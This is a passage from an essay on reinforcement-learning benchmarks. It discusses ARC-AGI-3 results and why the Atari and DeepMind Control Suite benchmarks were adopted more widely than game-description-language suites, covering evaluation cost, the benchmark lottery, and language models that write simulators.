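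ARC Prize has since begun to report both setups. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and those for the November models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as the Portuguese-language site TecStudio (2026) also reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter (Faisal, 2026).

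The adapter can thus add nearly 50 percentage points to a single model's score, so a ranking needs to compare models in the same setup. Scores in the standard setup have risen from 0.5% to 81.2% since March, which means the setup doesn't explain most of the progress. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so the models didn't succeed by trying everything.

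Smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open-weight model on one GPU without internet access. The agent tests hypotheses about each game with short sequences of actions and saves the confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

GPT-6 Astra kept notes too, in a shorthand it invented for each game. In one game, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote small programs that modelled the game and searched for solutions. Like EMPA, it made a symbolic description of an unfamiliar game, but nobody had given it a language for this.

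### Which tests need editable rules

A level generator is enough to test whether an agent can play new layouts, and Procgen shows that the generator can be an ordinary program. To test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, researchers need games that neither the agent nor its developers have seen. GVGAI's organisers wrote such games in VGDL and ARC Prize's developers wrote them in Python, but keeping the games secret and varied mattered more than the language.

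Researchers need editable rules to find out whether an agent notices a changed rule, or which part of a game's behaviour it relies on, because these tests compare two versions of a game that differ in one known respect. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include such pairs, so a perfect score on it does not show that a model would pass AutumnBench's change-detection test. A description language is the most convenient way to make the pairs, but HackAtari makes them by changing the game's memory, and researchers can also edit the source code of a programmed simulator.

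A description language is most useful for checking whether an agent has inferred the right rules. A person could compare GPT-6 Astra's notes with the Python code of an ARC-AGI-3 game, but would have to interpret both, and the notes may leave out much of the model's reasoning. With EMPA, a program could make the comparison because the agent's inferred rules and the game are written in the same language. However, the test only works for agents that state their beliefs in that language, and the DQN-style agents that researchers usually train on Atari games do not.

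## Why the Atari and control benchmarks were adopted more widely

Description languages let researchers edit the rules, which allows tests that are hard to run on Atari games. Even so, Soemers and colleagues state that RL researchers use these languages less than ALE or the Control Suite. They give no figures, so it is worth checking how large the gap is before asking why it exists.

### Measuring the gap

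Citation counts are a poor measure, because researchers often cite a benchmark without running anything on it. (Soemers and colleagues themselves cite Griddly and MiniHack in this way.) It is more informative to look at which environments people include when they assemble a collection for others to use or study. Four examples date from between 2019 and 2026:

- *SLM Lab* (2019) presents a library of RL algorithms, tested on 77 environments.
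- Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *RL Unplugged*, released recorded experience for offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting.
- Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024), in *Open RL Benchmark*, describe a public archive of nearly 25,000 training runs, which took more than eight years of computing time.
- Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, surveyed RL environments. They evaluated 2,183 papers and chose more than 200 environments for closer study. Their main table of single-agent environments has 35 entries.

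| Collection | Atari games | Simulated bodies | Description-language suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLM Lab*, 2019 | 62 | 11 tasks | None |
| Gulcehre and colleagues, 2020 | 46 | 9 Control Suite tasks and 11 related ones | None |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Included | MuJoCo, Bullet and others | None listed |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026, main table | Included | MuJoCo and others | No GVGAI, Griddly or MiniHack |

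The pattern is consistent, but the table shows which benchmarks a few teams selected, not how many papers used each one. A team may also include Atari because it is already popular, which makes it more popular still. A benchmark's absence from a team's list is weak evidence that it is little used. The Control Suite is plainly a standard benchmark, yet Huang and colleagues do not name it among their environments, and Luo and colleagues omit it from their main table and list it only in a later one about types of input.

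*Escape Room* (2018) counts papers, but only on hierarchical RL, in which an agent divides a task into subtasks. Of the 42 papers it covers, all published at the AAAI conference since 2010, only three used ALE. Another 44 environments appeared in one paper each, and most of the environments had no public source code. ALE was therefore a standard for deep RL rather than for all of RL, and in hierarchical RL its main competition came from environments that researchers had built for their own use.

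Castro points out that when scores on a benchmark become hard to improve, researchers have an incentive to move to one where gains come more easily. Researchers leaving Atari could have moved to benchmarks written in description languages, but 23 of the 35 entries in the 2026 survey's main table are web, software, mathematics and reasoning tasks, mostly for language models.

This evidence therefore shows a gap in adoption, at least within deep RL, but it isn't enough to tell whether ALE has ten or a thousand times as many users as GVGAI.

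### What a fair comparison costs

Luo and colleagues complain that researchers often choose environments for their popularity rather than their suitability. Voelcker and colleagues similarly found that papers seldom justify the choice. But choosing a popular benchmark is practical, because comparing algorithms takes less work when everyone uses the same one.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined the RL papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 144 that were not mainly theoretical, 131 (91%) compared the performance of at least two methods on one or more environments. Only 51 (35%) included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works, which Jordan and colleagues call scientific testing.

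Jordan and colleagues then calculated how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. Results vary with the random seed, the number that determines a run's chance events, so researchers have to average over several seeds. The team ran eight algorithms on 14 small environments, about 334,000 times for each algorithm-environment pair, or roughly 37 million runs in all. From these runs, they could calculate each algorithm's true average performance almost exactly. They then drew small samples from the results, treated each as a separate study with between 10 and 1,000 seeds, and checked how often its 95% confidence intervals missed the true value.

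Jordan and colleagues concluded that the confidence intervals are not trustworthy with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead in every environment. Many highly cited papers use one, three or five. They estimate that proper evaluation would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation.

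The tests used small problems such as balancing a pole, so the exact numbers may not apply to Atari. Aitchison and colleagues estimated that a single run of Rainbow on all 57 games would have cost about $36,000. If Atari also needed 100 seeds, the runs would cost $3.6 million for Rainbow alone.

Even at the usual low standard, reusing published scores saves a lot of computation. Suppose a researcher wants to compare a new algorithm with five older ones on 57 Atari games, using five seeds, and each run takes a week on one GPU, as it did for DQN. Running all six algorithms takes 6 × 5 × 57 = 1,710 GPU-weeks, but copying the older algorithms' scores from earlier papers reduces this to 285. A new benchmark has no published scores to copy, so the researcher has to run all six algorithms and also find good settings for the five older ones. Poorly chosen settings can undermine a paper's comparison,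 as the dispute over SimPLe and Rainbow showed.

*CURL* (2020), which introduced a method for learning from images, is unusually explicit about this motive. One of its four reasons for using the Control Suite is that several recent papers had supplied enough baselines to compare against. The others are that the tasks are varied and fairly difficult, that they are relevant to robots, and that existing methods needed too much experience to learn them from images. It also uses the 26 games of Atari 100k, because multiple papers had already established that test and human scores were available.

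Huang and colleagues built their archive so that researchers would routinely reuse stored runs instead of repeating them. They also show that published scores are often not enough for a comparison. For example, the developers of Cleanba, a fast implementation of two RL algorithms, wanted to compare it with earlier implementations of one of them, IMPALA. The earlier teams had published only smoothed curves, for a set of games that did not quite match the standard 57, so Cleanba's developers had to rerun the experiments. Reusing published results therefore saves less than the calculation above suggests, although researchers who want to avoid rerunning experiments may still accept an imperfect comparison.

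Jordan and colleagues think researchers should rely less on rankings and do more scientific testing, which can take much less computation. In one of their examples, an agent explores a grid of four rooms. They varied the chance that a move goes in a random direction, which affects how easily the agent reaches the farthest room by accident. At every setting, agents that sometimes restarted from rarely visited places spent more time in the farthest room than agents that earned a bonus for novelty.

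Description languages suit experiments like this because they make it easy to change one feature at a time. If such experiments became more common, a large stock of published scores would matter less, and description languages might become more attractive. That is speculation, and a four-room grid is so simple that most researchers would program it directly instead of using a description language.

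### An early success and a stock of scores

The incentive to reuse a benchmark explains why a benchmark keeps its lead, but not how ALE gained one. The usual explanation is DQN, whose 2015 paper Castro calls the likely turning point in the adoption of RL outside universities. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead credits the benchmark itself, calling it "arguably the initial driver" of deep RL.

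DQN's fame can explain why others adopted ALE afterwards, but not why DeepMind used it in the first place. Personal connections may have helped, since Bellemare and Veness, two of ALE's four creators, also co-authored the 2015 DQN paper. VGDL was not a practical alternative when DeepMind began this work. The first papers on it appeared only in 2013, the same year as the first DQN paper, and GVGAI had no track for learning agents until 2017.

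AlphaZero is evidence against the idea that benchmarks become standard because of landmark results. Its success in Go, chess and shogi was at least as famous as DQN's, and Ludii can describe games of this kind, but no description language became a standard in deep RL as a result. This is probably because DeepMind had adapted the program to each of the three games by hand, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work needed those games and not a language for describing others. The Control Suite became a standard without a comparable success. When it came out, existing algorithms could already do well on most of its tasks.

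The Control Suite is also evidence that a benchmark could arrive late and still succeed. It appeared in 2018, the same year that GVGAI was connected to Gym. Comparing the two comes closest to a controlled experiment on adoption, although they differed in several ways.

| | Control Suite | GVGAI through Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms in the first paper | 3 | 3 |
| Tasks or games with scores | 28 | 8 |
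| Training per task | Up to 100 million steps | 1 million frames |
| Nearest established benchmark | Gym's MuJoCo tasks, with very similar bodies | Atari, with different rules and scoring |
| Makers | DeepMind | Researchers linked to the GVGAI competition |

The Control Suite and GVGAI's learning platform both began with published scores for three algorithms, so having some scores to compare with was not enough for wide adoption. Only the Control Suite accumulated many more. Within two years, *CURL* could cite several sets of results on it, whereas only a few papers ever used GVGAI's platform.

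The Atari and control benchmarks were probably adopted more widely because more researchers could use them without changing their research. Anyone who had developed an algorithm on Gym's walking bodies could try it on the Control Suite's, and would want to know whether it still worked. A researcher with an Atari agent could connect it to GVGAI, but would find slow games, short levels and few points to learn from. This is an inference, since none of these papers includes a survey of researchers' reasons for choosing a benchmark.

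### The games themselves

Bellemare and colleagues chose games that outsiders had written for ALE, partly to avoid bias. They also stress that the games were well known. The Atari console had more than 500 original games, and some, such as *Adventure* and *Pitfall!*, are icons of early video gaming. Gulcehre and colleagues also say they included environments familiar to the research community, although by 2020 that familiarity came from earlier papers as much as from childhood.

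Independence and familiarity do not explain why some benchmarks spread and others did not, though they may have helped to persuade people that ALE was a fair test in its early years. Ludii was adopted less, even though its library includes traditional games that are centuries older than Atari and could not have been designed to suit a learning algorithm. The Control Suite was widely adopted, although DeepMind's researchers designed the tasks themselves and checked that their own kind of algorithm could solve them.

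Speed also explains only part of the difference in adoption. GVGAI was far too slow for deep RL, but Griddly and MiniHack were fast and still did not displace ALE. *RobocupGym* (2024) describes the standard Atari test as computationally intensive, and running 200 million frames on each of 57 games takes 11.4 billion frames for every seed. Researchers evidently accepted this much computation as long as each game ran fast enough to train on.

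### Interfaces, laboratories and research communities

Soemers and colleagues suspect that shared conventions helped to limit the adoption of some description languages. After DQN, networks with one output per action soon became normal. Gym's interface also requires a declared action space, and may then have entrenched the assumption that every possible action is known in advance. This explanation is consistent with the trouble researchers had with Ludii and PDDL.

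But VGDL games use the same six actions, and researchers could run GVGAI, Griddly and MiniHack through Gym. An awkward action space could keep a language from being adopted in deep RL, but a convenient one wasn't enough to get it adopted. The Control Suite became a standard even though it has its own interface. Having popular benchmarks available in one place may have mattered more. *Learning to Play* notes that Gym incorporated ALE, and Castro observes that most RL agents now access ALE through general libraries, such as Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, which also offer other popular benchmarks. A researcher who installs such a library can run Atari games immediately but has to find Griddly separately.

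Support from large laboratories looks like a stronger explanation, though ALE and MiniHack don't fit it well. DeepMind produced DQN and the Control Suite, OpenAI produced Gym, and large companies could afford experiments that others could not. But ALE began as a master's project at a university. MiniHack is a description-language suite from Meta AI, one of the largest AI laboratories. *MiniHack* promised researchers new tasks "without any arduous engineering", and the laboratory presented it at NeurIPS, where many deep RL researchers would have seen it.

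Other description languages came from researchers who rarely worked on deep RL. PDDL came from planning, GDL from general game playing and VGDL from game AI. In the GVGAI competitions, the planning tracks attracted far more entries than the learning track. Researchers who work on search have little use for a benchmark that doesn't provide a forward model. If a benchmark's best-known results depend on that model, deep RL researchers have little reason to use it.

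This explanation doesn't easily fit MiniHack either, because deep RL researchers made it for others in their field. Samvelyan and colleagues argued that the field's widely used benchmarks were not designed to test specific abilities. Luo and colleagues include the NetHack Learning Environment, on which MiniHack runs, in their table of benchmarks that use images, so they knew the underlying game even though MiniHack is missing from the main table.

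MiniHack is the most useful case for narrowing down the causes. It is faster than ALE, works through Gym, has a fixed list of actions and comes from a large laboratory with deep RL expertise. It lacked ALE's famous early result and large body of comparable scores, and its flexibility made comparable scores harder to accumulate. This suggests that the self-reinforcing causes mattered, but only by elimination. MiniHack also came eight years after ALE, and without a count of the papers that used it, its lower adoption is partly an assumption.

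### The hardware lottery and the benchmark lottery

Sara Hooker introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Soemers and colleagues apply this idea to environments, warning that researchers who use only very fast simulators will become too narrow in their focus. They would rather see algorithms that need less experience.

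Some of the details fit this argument well. A network that produces all its action values in one pass makes good use of a GPU, so this design suits games with a short, fixed list of actions. Ludax and PuzzleJAX had to represent games as fixed-size arrays, and games with long chains of rules gained less from the GPU.

GPU support does not explain why researchers originally chose Atari. An emulator imitates a 1970s console one instruction at a time, and GPUs are not designed for that kind of work. Soemers and colleagues cite a project that moved Atari emulation to GPUs in 2020, when ALE had already been a standard for years. Developers later moved many of the Control Suite's tasks to GPUs too. In both cases, the benchmark was already popular when programmers adapted it to the new hardware. Programmers take longer to adapt less popular benchmarks.

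The *benchmark lottery* is a related idea that Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues proposed in 2021. They argued that an algorithm can appear superior because of the tasks researchers happen to use. The weight given to each task can have the same effect. Suppose two algorithms have these scores, on a scale where 1 is best:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights | Task 2 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
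| Algorithm A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Algorithm B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Algorithm A wins with equal weights, but B wins if the second task counts twice as much. Neither weighting is obviously correct. Jordan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that equal weights led to misleading claims of superhuman performance on Atari.

They tested a remedy in which an imaginary opponent sets the weights, so that no algorithm can come first just because the weights favour it. This is fairer but makes the results less certain. With 100 seeds, the average confidence interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 under equal weights, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

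The lottery can also affect which benchmarks survive. Researchers keep the algorithms that do well on Atari and MuJoCo and build new ones from them. Those algorithms expect images or joint readings and a fixed set of actions. They often do badly on description-language benchmarks, as DQN did on GVGAI's unseen levels, which leaves the researcher with little to publish. An algorithm that reads a game's rules before playing could not show its advantage in ALE, because ALE provides no rules to read. This feedback is an inference from the cases, and no study has measured it.

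### The case for description languages

Soemers and colleagues accept that programmed benchmarks are convenient for researchers. They are mainly concerned with people who have a problem that RL might solve but who cannot program a simulator. With a suitable language, they could describe the problem themselves, and a compiler would produce the simulator. Experts in other fields could contribute new benchmarks in the same way.

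In a survey of people who work on AI in commercial game studios and industrial research laboratories, respondents said they depended too much on engineers and found it difficult to design tasks for RL agents. A small organisation without engineers would presumably have more trouble. People with little or no programming experience have written games for Ludii, which is some direct evidence that description languages can reduce this dependence.

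The other half of the case is that an agent could read the description. An ordinary policy, π(*a* | *s*), chooses an action from the state alone. Soemers and colleagues propose giving it the description *c* as well:

π(*a* | *s*, *c*)

Suppose a game has two equally common versions, one with a reward of 1 behind the left door and the other with the reward behind the right door. The doors look identical, and the agent gets one try. An agent that sees only the doors will average 0.5, however long it has trained. An agent that understands the rules can get 1 every time, even in a version it has never played. Similarly, nobody expects a newcomer to play a board game well before hearing the rules, but some people can play sensibly straight afterwards.

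Researchers already give agents part of a task's description, such as the coordinates of a goal or a short instruction. A complete description also lets a program generate new games and train on them. Generating new games may be necessary, because Soemers and colleagues mapped 1,059 board games in Ludii and found large gaps between groups of similar games.

There is little evidence that RL agents can use descriptions in this way. Soemers and colleagues mention an earlier study that used board games' descriptions to transfer learning between them, but only to a small degree, and its designers specified the transfer method by hand. GVGAI-LLM is more encouraging, since a language model that read the rules in English matched the best search program's average without any practice. However, the model had already learned English, while an RL agent would have to learn what the description means from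 scratch.

Research culture may also be an obstacle. ALE's creators deliberately withheld the rules from their agents, and many deep RL researchers consider learning without being given them part of the challenge. Soemers and colleagues ask reviewers not to treat an agent that reads descriptions as less general, which suggests they expect some reviewers to do so.

### Objections, and language models that write simulators

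Soemers and colleagues concede that a single environment is easier to program directly, and that a project with enough at stake, such as controlling a fusion reactor, can afford engineers. They also concede that environments written in common description languages tend to run more slowly than ordinary programs. They expect a trade-off between a language's ease of use and its generality, and acknowledge that they have no quantitative evidence about which languages are easier to use.

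They respond to the objection about speed by arguing that slow simulators give researchers another reason to develop algorithms that need less experience. That may be good for the field, but it gives an individual researcher no reason to choose a slower benchmark. Ludax addresses the objection better, but so far it supports only a limited range of board games.

Language models pose a more serious challenge to description languages, because a user can now describe a problem in English and ask a model to write the simulator in Python. Soemers and colleagues discuss a 2024 system that did this with promising results but still needed an expert to read the code and point out mistakes. Models have since become much better at programming. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, wrote small simulations of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them. For someone who can read code, saving a few hours of programming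 is no longer a strong reason to learn a description language.

Users who cannot read Python may have trouble checking a program that a model writes. The ordinary rules of tic-tac-toe, for example, do not specify what happens if an agent chooses an occupied cell, so the program has to add a rule that these users may never find out about. The designers of a description language can define what happens in such cases once, in the compiler, for every game. The part that differs between games is then short enough for a non-programmer to read.

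Soemers and colleagues therefore suggest having a language model turn English into a description, which the user corrects before the compiler runs. The Ludax experiment showed that language models can write in an unfamiliar description language. But a model could also explain a Python program in plain English or write tests for it, and that may be enough for some users. No study has compared how many errors people catch with each method.

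This benefit also goes mainly to people who do not choose RL benchmarks. Nearly all the researchers who do choose them can read Python, so switching to a description language would mean giving up many comparable scores for a convenience they need less than most people do.
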